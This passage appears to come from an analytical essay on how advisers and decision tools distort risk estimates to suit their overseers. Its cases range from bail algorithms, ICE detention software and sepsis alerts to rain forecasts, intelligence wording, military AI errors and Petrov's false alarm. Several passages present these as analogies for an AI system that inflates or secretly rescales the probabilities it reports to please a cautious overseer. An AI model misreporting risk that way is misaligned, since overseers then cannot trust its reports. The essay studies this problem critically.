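There is therefore strong evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own, but weaker evidence that the effect comes from reduced blame. Judges may have deferred to the legislature, been persuaded that money bail does more harm than they had assumed, or preferred not to give a reason for overriding the advice. Each of these would also increase leniency without changing anyone's estimate of risk.

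Although bail decisions became more lenient, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points. Some of the defendants who benefited would probably have paid bail and left jail anyway.

### Judges before an election

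Advice to detain should have the opposite effect on blame, especially when voters may hear that a judge ignored it. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government estimates that 87% of about 12,000 state appellate and general trial judges face voters at some point.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges during competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants anyway. Just before the election, the judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the advice to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) changed little.

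The timing makes it hard to attribute the change to better judgment. The judges had the same tool before and after the vote, and if they had learned to trust it, the change would presumably have lasted. But the comparison cannot separate following the algorithm from being harsher toward risky defendants, because the algorithm recommends detaining those defendants. Judges with no algorithm might also have detained more of them before an election.

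The small change in misconduct is also weak evidence that the extra detentions were useless. Suppose judges released 10 percentage points fewer of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. These extra detentions would involve only 2% of all defendants. If 30% of the people detained would otherwise have skipped court or committed a crime, the overall misconduct rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points, which would be difficult to detect with 17 judges.

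Overrides are informative only if judges know something the algorithm doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm at the same release rate. This removes differences in how judges weigh the two kinds of error, because a judge who overrode only because of a stricter or more lenient threshold would then do as well as the algorithm. The study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

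On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random which cases to override. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so how often a judge overrides the algorithm doesn't show whether that judge is worth listening to.

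The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points. The researchers see this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright suggests that it could equally reflect fear of public scrutiny. An overreaction would mean the judges' beliefs about risk had changed, whereas fear of scrutiny would change only the consequences they expected from a mistake.

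### An immigration tool that moved toward its users

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to help officers decide whether to detain immigrants or release them while their cases proceed. Before June 5, 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the software recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

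Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that the change halved releases, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detention for many people it would previously have treated differently. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of those to detain.

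The drop came suddenly when the software changed, so a gradual shift in attitudes is unlikely to explain it. However, ICE changed the tool's flight risk scores and its recommendations at the same time, and Hausman could not separate their effects. Officers, unlike judges, also answer to supervisors and may have read the change as an order. Designers should be cautious in either case, because a hidden software setting had the effect of a policy change.

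The tool's earlier history is closer to the problem of a system that learns its overseer's preferences. The Obama administration introduced it in 2012 partly to encourage officers to detain fewer people. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers objected to an early version more often when it was lenient, disagreeing with 33% of its ratings of low risk to public safety and 18% of its ratings of high risk.

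In January 2014, ICE headquarters responded by announcing changes to the tool that put more weight on criminal records, so that fewer people would be rated low-risk. According to a memo, the goal was a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations. Officers did come to disagree with the tool less often. With the version in use before the 2016 election, they disputed 20% of low-risk ratings and 2% of high-risk ones.

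Administrators rewrote the rules by hand; no algorithm learned the changes from rewards. They also had other reasons for the changes, including new enforcement priorities, and one later edit made the tool more lenient by giving minor traffic offenses less weight. But an engineer who retrained a model to reduce overrides would be automating the same procedure. The officers would agree with the tool more often even if it became worse at estimating risk.

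Overrides can also change for reasons unrelated to the cases. On September 26, 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers' disagreement with low-risk ratings had averaged 26% in the surrounding weeks. According to Koulish and Calvo, it was 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after, although the algorithm had not changed. The first presidential debate was also on the evening of the endorsement, so the endorsement may not be the only cause. Either way, the predictions of a model trained on those two days of overrides would reflect the election more than flight risk.

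Auditing can add to the imbalance. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. Government inspectors sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers had not adequately justified 71% of them. The inspectors recommended that ICE require officers to document their reasons for departing from the tool's advice. Written reasons help anyone checking the tool, but when nearly all the advice is to detain, the extra work falls mainly on officers who release people.

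### Why most hospital alerts are false

Hospital software warns staff about far more dangers than materialize. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions. Clinicians overrode about 80% of the alerts, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

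A high override rate could mean that doctors are ignoring danger or that they are sensibly dismissing irrelevant warnings. Estimates of the share of inappropriate overrides in the reviewed studies range from 3% to over 90%. Only five of the studies measured what happened to patients.

Doctors seem to use some of what they know about a patient when deciding whether to accept an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts overall. They accepted 96% when the patient had not used such a drug before, but 40% when the patient had. If a patient has already taken the drug without trouble, the doctor has a reason to doubt the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts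 based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the danger that overriding alerts becomes a habit and staff then miss the ones that matter.

When a condition is rare, most alerts for it are false alarms, even if the alert system is fairly accurate. Suppose a system flags 60% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrongly flags 10% of patients without it. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 patients at three base rates.

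| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 198 | 967 | 132 | 83% |
| 10% | 600 | 900 | 400 | 60% |
| 33% | 1,980 | 670 | 1,320 | 25% |

The alert distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well in every row. It wrongly flags a tenth of the patients without sepsis, and in the first row these false alarms far outnumber the sepsis cases it detects.

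The first row resembles conditions in American hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer version of a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. Of 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, 3.3% involved sepsis. At a cutoff that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

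The cutoff may be high enough even with a false discovery rate of 83%. The flagged patients' 17% risk is still above a threshold of 10%, and the right threshold could be far lower if acting only means going to look at the patient.

But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis developed within four hours after only 2 to 4% of scores above the cutoff. Staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 such scores to find one patient about to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts for a time after the first.

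An alert also adds no information if it arrives after the doctor has recognized the illness, though it may become part of the record that a jury later sees. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the older Epic model raised alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 emergency visits at two county hospitals in 2023. About 31% of the patients with alerts had sepsis during the visit, but only 7.6% of the alerts were correct within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

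### What changes when a hospital moves the cutoff

Staff often see an alarm without a usable probability. The newer Epic model gives a score from 0 to 100, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cautions that the score is not an absolute probability. Each health system chooses the score at which an alert appears. The four systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed cutoffs of 14, 29, 35 and 37 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so a doctor who moved between them could not assume that a score of 30 meant the same thing at each.

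A stricter warning rule can remove many false alarms with a modest increase in missed cases. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* compared a rule that warned whenever the predicted probability passed 50% with one that required several such warnings within a set time. On past patient records, the stricter rule reduced the study's false-alarm ratio from 21% to 3% and the share of sepsis cases caught from 93% to 88%.

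The published rates imply that about half the patients in this test had sepsis. If only 3.3% did, as in the four health systems, 14% of the patients flagged by the simple rule would have sepsis, and 48% of those flagged by the stricter one. The stricter rule would still be a large improvement, but about half of its alerts would be false. Because the test used old records, it cannot show whether staff would be more attentive to the remaining alerts.

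Switching to a better risk score can help more than adjusting the cutoff for alerts. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six ways of predicting that a hospital patient is about to deteriorate, using 362,926 patient encounters. At the high-risk cutoffs, the median warning time was one hour for Epic's deterioration score, eight hours for a simple score that staff can work out by hand, and eleven hours for the best machine-learning model. No cutoff gave the Epic score a favorable tradeoff between the number of alerts and the cases it detected.

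Yet an alert built on that same Epic score may have helped patients at Stanford Hospital. The alert went out only when a patient's score reached 65. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest score was just under 65 with those who just reached it, since the two groups should have been about equally sick. At the cutoff, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1) in emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. There was no such drop at 65 before the hospital introduced the alert.

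The alert displayed a warning and instructions for the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes, so the study measures the combined effect of the score, the alarm and the meeting. Staff also decide when to transfer a patient or make an emergency call. A meeting could reduce both by making patients healthier or by making staff more comfortable with leaving a patient on the ward. Deaths, which don't depend on such decisions, showed no clear change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful benefit or harm.

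Comparing patients whose alerts staff answered with those whose alerts they ignored is much less reliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* made this comparison for 2,906 high-risk alerts. Staff reassessed or treated 48% of the patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of these had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The study adjusted for known differences between the groups, but staff may have chosen to reassess or treat patients who were easier to save. In both groups, about 98% or more of the alerts were not followed by an arrest, so staff who ignored one would rarely have seen anything go wrong.

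### The wet bias in rain forecasts

Weather forecasters, unlike bail judges, always find out whether they were right, because acting on a rain forecast doesn't change whether it rains or hide the result. If checking forecasts against outcomes were enough to keep forecasters honest, public rain forecasts should be well calibrated.

Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim's 2008 paper *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* covered 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but the channel overstated the chance of rain overall, especially from April to September. Its probabilities below 30% and above 90% were poorly calibrated, and it avoided 50% in forecasts more than six days ahead.

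In the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver reports that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasts from the government's National Weather Service were much closer to the observed frequencies, while local television stations did worst. Silver argues that television forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain because people blame them for rain that spoils a picnic but treat an unexpectedly sunny day as a bonus. A Weather Channel executive told Silver that forecasts with no bias toward rain would probably get the company into trouble.

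If the forecast says 20% on days when the real risk of rain is 5%, someone who takes an umbrella at any risk above 10% will carry it on all of those days. A proper scoring rule would penalize the exaggeration, but viewers don't use one. Forecasters are therefore still rewarded for overstating the chance of rain, even though the outcomes are public.

This is the closest everyday parallel to a system that inflates risk to please a cautious overseer, but it is also the least controlled evidence in these records. The Weather Channel, local stations and the government differ in audience, staff and methods as well as in what they gain from pleasing viewers. Bickel and Kim attribute the errors at the low and high ends to the channel's procedure for producing forecasts. Commercial pressure could have shaped that procedure, but we can't tell from the calibration figures alone whether it did. The executive's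 admission is better evidence of motive.

As in the dot experiments, a viewer who keeps track of forecasts and outcomes can learn to correct a steady bias and read a 20% forecast as 5%. But if the forecaster later removes the bias without telling anyone, that viewer will ignore a real risk of 20%.

### Do repeated false alarms make people stop listening?

People may stop heeding forecasters who warn too often. In their 2009 paper *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in US tornado records from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

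They also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. Forecasters therefore could not expect to save lives just by issuing more warnings, because the loss of trust would offset the benefit of detecting more tornadoes. But false alarms were not randomly assigned to places. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also differ in housing, terrain or the time of day when storms arrive, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers measure.

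Surveys cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. People's estimates of how often warnings were false did not track the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. People who don't know the false-alarm rate are probably not responding to it directly, but they might respond to the last few warnings they remember. They may also act differently during a real warning than they say they would in a survey.

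*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, reports an experiment that involved no real danger but controlled the rate of false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. Each group received advice with a different rate of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

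## Intelligence analysis and military decision support

Intelligence analysts have usually expressed uncertainty in words, whereas weather services have given the public percentages for decades. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies as a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a historian who helped write the estimate and later ran the CIA office responsible for such documents, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance.

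The phrase had let people who disagreed about the risk sign the same document. A reader who would act only if the risk was at least 50% could not have known from it whether to act. Kent proposed fixed meanings for a short list of terms, so that "almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and the CIA never made his list compulsory.

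### Iraq and the new standard

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had not adequately explained to policymakers how uncertain their judgments were.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb traced part of the error to an earlier miss. After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program and were determined not to do so again. The attacks of September 11, 2001, strengthened that resolve. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it described a climate that discouraged doubt about the accepted view. So the fear of a miss can distort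 a probability estimate before any overseer sees it, even if nobody rewards analysts for echoing their superiors.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain about Iraq but would probably not have reversed their conclusion. Whether less certainty would have changed the decision depends on the overseer's threshold for acting. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to even a 1% chance that terrorists were getting help with a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. An overseer with a 1% threshold considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If that overseer had applied the threshold to Iraq, they would have acted on a reported probability of 10% or 60% as readily as on one of 95%.

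In 2004 Congress ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt common analytic standards, which became Intelligence Community Directive 203. Since 2015 the directive has included a table of probability terms. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the directive, shows which readers cannot tell from the term alone whether to act, because the probability at which they would act falls within the term's range.

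| Term | Probability | Readers left in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Miss is 19 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Miss is 4 to 19 times as bad |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Miss is 1.2 to 4 times as bad |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | The errors are about equally bad |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | False alarm is 1.2 to 4 times as bad as a miss |
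| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | False alarm is 4 to 19 times as bad |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | False alarm is 19 to 99 times as bad |

The terms work well for a reader who considers the two errors equally bad, since only "roughly even chance" leaves that reader unsure. They work less well for the readers in the 1,000-case example, because the public's threshold of 10% falls in the middle of "very unlikely" and the overseer's threshold of 2% falls inside "almost no chance." Putting both the 1% and the 5% cases in the lowest category would have the same drawback as the open pooling described earlier.

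The categories also discard information that good forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to broad categories, including those that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

Readers don't reliably learn the official meanings either. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested ways of presenting the directive's terms to 924 people. With no guidance, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. A link to the table or a pop-up note did little to help. Printing the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)," raised the match rate to 66%.

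### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. That confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the subject. The directive prohibits analysts from stating both in the same sentence because readers easily confuse them. This distinction resembles the earlier one between chance and lack of knowledge, and both matter most to an overseer who has time to gather more evidence.

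Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser propose in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) that analysts say how much new information could change their estimate, as well as how reliable the existing evidence is. The overseer could then judge how much they would gain by waiting for more information before deciding.

A confidence level is easy to misread when it is given without a probability. In January 2025, a CIA spokesperson said that the agency judged "with low confidence" that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. The statement combined likelihood and confidence in one sentence and gave a number for neither, so a reader could not tell whether the agency put the probability at 51% or 75%.

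### Do numbers make officials more willing to act?

Some intelligence officers resist percentages because they fear a number will look more scientific than it is and will encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants considered hypothetical proposals for risky actions, and some read assessments in words while others read them in numbers.

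Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering further information, possibly because a number makes the chance of failure harder to overlook. Someone who reads that an operation will "probably" succeed may think about success, whereas "65%" also implies a 35% chance of failure.

Numbers had a worse effect on the people making the estimates, who became more overconfident when they had to give a percentage, especially if they were poor at estimating. An institution that wants numbers therefore has to check and train the people who produce them. It also has to check any software that supplies probabilities.

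The experiment is encouraging for designers who want to report percentages, because its results make it less likely that numerical estimates alone make officials more willing to act. But the officials who took part faced no inquiry if they held back and an attack followed. The action in these scenarios also wasn't always a precaution, since a risky operation can fail in public and end careers. The results don't show how much a numerical estimate would restrain an official who fears being blamed for a miss.

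### Underconfidence among Canadian analysts

David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from the reports of one Canadian intelligence unit with what happened in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The unit's analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to their judgments. They were good at distinguishing events that would occur from those that would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated.

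Most of the remaining error was underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were closer to 50% than their record justified, so events they called likely happened more often than predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on forecasts that mattered more to policy. Laboratory studies, by contrast, generally find that people are overconfident on difficult questions.

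Blame for misses, though an obvious possible explanation, should produce a different pattern. An analyst who fears missing a threat should overstate the probability of every threat, including those that are already likely. The invented numbers below compare such an analyst, who multiplies the odds of every threat by 2.25, with one who is only underconfident.

| How often the threat is real | Report from an underconfident analyst | Report from an analyst who fears misses |
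|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% |

The two analysts give the same report when a threat is unlikely and differ when it is likely. The Canadian analysts' forecasts resemble the middle column, so fear of misses alone does not explain them. Fear of being badly wrong in either direction fits better. If an event doesn't happen, an analyst who gave it 80% is easier to forgive than one who gave it 95%. Analysts have most reason to consider this when a forecast is difficult or a minister will rely on it. Mandel and Barnes also consider accountability to demanding readers a plausible cause. A more direct test would compare forecasts of threats with forecasts of welcome events, because fear of misses should inflate only the forecasts of threats.

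For an overseer who worries about rare threats, the cause of the underconfidence hardly matters, because a 10% risk reported as 20% leads to extra false alarms. The remedy is also the same as long as the distortion is consistent. Mandel and Barnes found that recalibrating the forecasts removed much of the underconfidence, which they could do only because the analysts had recorded numbers. The study covers one unit with an unusual commitment to scoring its forecasts, so other agencies may be much less accurate.

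### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers varied what participants learned about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

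People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could increase overreliance. People's reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether they thought the adviser was a person or a machine.

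The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. More recent evidence also comes largely from outside the armed forces. Defense One (2026), in an article on AI and military judgment, cites Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes relied on an answer they knew was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender." It would be a serious problem in a command center, but officers have training, procedures and colleagues that chatbot users at home lack, although they also have less time.

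### The report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

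*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the accounts that four people familiar with the episode gave CNN. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

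One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war." All four sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, says CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Summaries of the story differ on the source of the mistake, which Schuler attributes to the chatbot and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes to the analyst.

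None of these accounts mentions a probability or a confidence level. The chatbot may have expressed doubt and the analyst left it out, or it may have expressed none. In either case, the operation stopped only after somebody went back to the evidence. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

A hypothetical example shows why the format matters. Suppose that 90% of reports like this are correct when analysts write and check them in the usual way, but only 30% are correct when a chatbot draws the conclusion and nobody checks it. If one report in ten is unchecked and all reports look alike, a commander should give each an 84% chance of being correct. That figure is calibrated for reports as a whole but far too high for the unchecked ones. A commander who considers a needless boarding as bad as letting the components through would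 board whenever the chance exceeded 50%, and so would act on either kind of report. If the report stated that an AI had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked it, the commander would lower the figure to 30% and not board.

An incident like this shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. One false report among 100 written with AI would be alarming, but one among 100,000 might compare well with unaided analysts, and nobody has published the actual rate. The errors that reach the press are also unrepresentative. A false alarm would usually come to light because boarding a ship reveals its cargo, whereas a ship that an AI wrongly cleared would sail on unnoticed. A collection of press reports would therefore make AI look more prone to false alarms than it is.

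Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspector general investigations into whether AI-enabled targeting has caused other significant failures that the public hasn't heard about, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). To estimate a failure rate, investigators would also have to count the cases where AI was used and nothing went wrong. The senators' letter relies on press reports, so it adds no independent evidence about the ship.

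### The school in Minab

The same letter cites a strike in which nobody caught the error in time. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts are higher. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives at least 175 and reports that an early Pentagon inquiry found a US "targeting error."

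Outdated data is the most likely cause of the strike on the school. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had based the coordinates on Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). EconoTimes, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that military records still labeled the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

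A US intelligence analyst may have recognized in 2019 that a site the US later bombed in Iran was a girls' school. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum post, reproduces the Russian state outlet RT's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. According to that summary, the analyst recorded the finding in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database used for planning strikes. The chain of sources is poor, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports that the military missed a note identifying the school.

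The role of AI is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human error. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System, the military's AI targeting software, recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

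These accounts are compatible. People could have left the record out of date, Maven could have turned the record into a recommendation, and an officer could have approved it. It is harder to tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The site was already in the database as a military facility, so planners working by hand might have chosen it too. But they would have worked more slowly, which would have given people more chances to look at a recent photograph.

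Livingstone cites a Washington Post report that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a careful check of one target takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 333 hours, or 14 people working for 24 hours straight. Even if 99% of the records were current, ten of the 1,000 targets would be wrong. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. But the time needed to confirm what is now on a site doesn't shrink in proportion unless the software also does that well.

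Approval by a person is little protection if that person consults the same outdated record as the software. The officer and the software would seem to offer two independent opinions while relying on one source. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists, who might have checked other sources, did not assess the site before the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he also called targeting a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

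The commander should have been warned that the record might be out of date. A label such as "Revolutionary Guard facility" does not show whether someone confirmed it last week or ten years ago. A system could show the label's source and the date it was last confirmed, and mark any site that nobody had recently examined as unverified. It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed any of this, whether it attached a probability to the target, or whether anyone looked at recent images. Investigators finished in April, according to RT's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by late October.

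Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the AI compares records with recent imagery or searches tools like the one that reportedly held the 2019 note, but an AI that relied only on the official database would still have approved the school as a target.

### When silence is mistaken for evidence

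A commander can also make a mistake by not knowing that a sensor has failed. Seck reports that when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy jets returning from a mission, the ship's systems had labeled them "unknown" instead of "friendly." The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, but it and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were wrongly believed to be working. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

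The missing signal was strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile only if the equipment worked. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. With working equipment, a friendly aircraft fails to identify itself 1% of the time and a hostile one always fails to. The likelihood ratio is 100, so silence raises the probability from 10% to 92%. With broken equipment, every aircraft is silent, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. A display that shows "unknown" in both situations hides the most important fact, which is whether the equipment works. It could instead show "no reply" when the equipment is working and "cannot check" when it isn't.

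### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known officer to discount an alarm. He was on duty at an early-warning center near Moscow on September 26, 1983, when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

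Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar also showed no missiles. He said he had a funny feeling in his gut as well. Defense One quotes a warning that experienced analysts may stop relying on such intuitions, which can be essential in unusual situations.

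Most of his reasoning can be expressed as likelihood ratios. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of an American attack on any given night were 1 to 100,000, and that the alarm was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. The alarm would raise the odds to 1 to 100. If a report of only five missiles was 20 times as likely to come from a malfunction as from a real attack, the odds would fall to 1 to 2,000. As with sepsis alerts, the rarity of the event can make even a "highly reliable" warning almost certainly false.

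Soviet leaders also had less reason to act on a warning than the horror of a nuclear attack suggests. Launching missiles in reply would not have stopped those already on their way, and could at most have saved Soviet weapons from being destroyed on the ground.

Petrov later said that he had thought the chances were about even, yet he reported a false alarm as if he were sure. By not passing on his uncertainty, he made part of the decision for the superiors he was advising, much as the system that secretly reports 5% as 1.5% does. Few people regret that he did. If he had reported "50%, based on one new satellite system, with no confirmation from radar," his superiors would have known his doubts and his evidence, but they would have had only a few minutes to make a far more dangerous choice.

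The army gave other officers little reason to imitate Petrov. It reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the crisis and did not reward him. Petrov said that honoring him would have meant blaming the people responsible for the system.

Petrov's fame also depends on his having been right. A colleague who distrusted every alarm would have made the same report that night for a worse reason, and nobody could distinguish the two from a record of the incident. Four years later, the crew of the frigate *Stark* tracked the Iraqi plane that went on to attack them, but did not treat it as a threat.

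## Tests of language models that report to a leaning overseer

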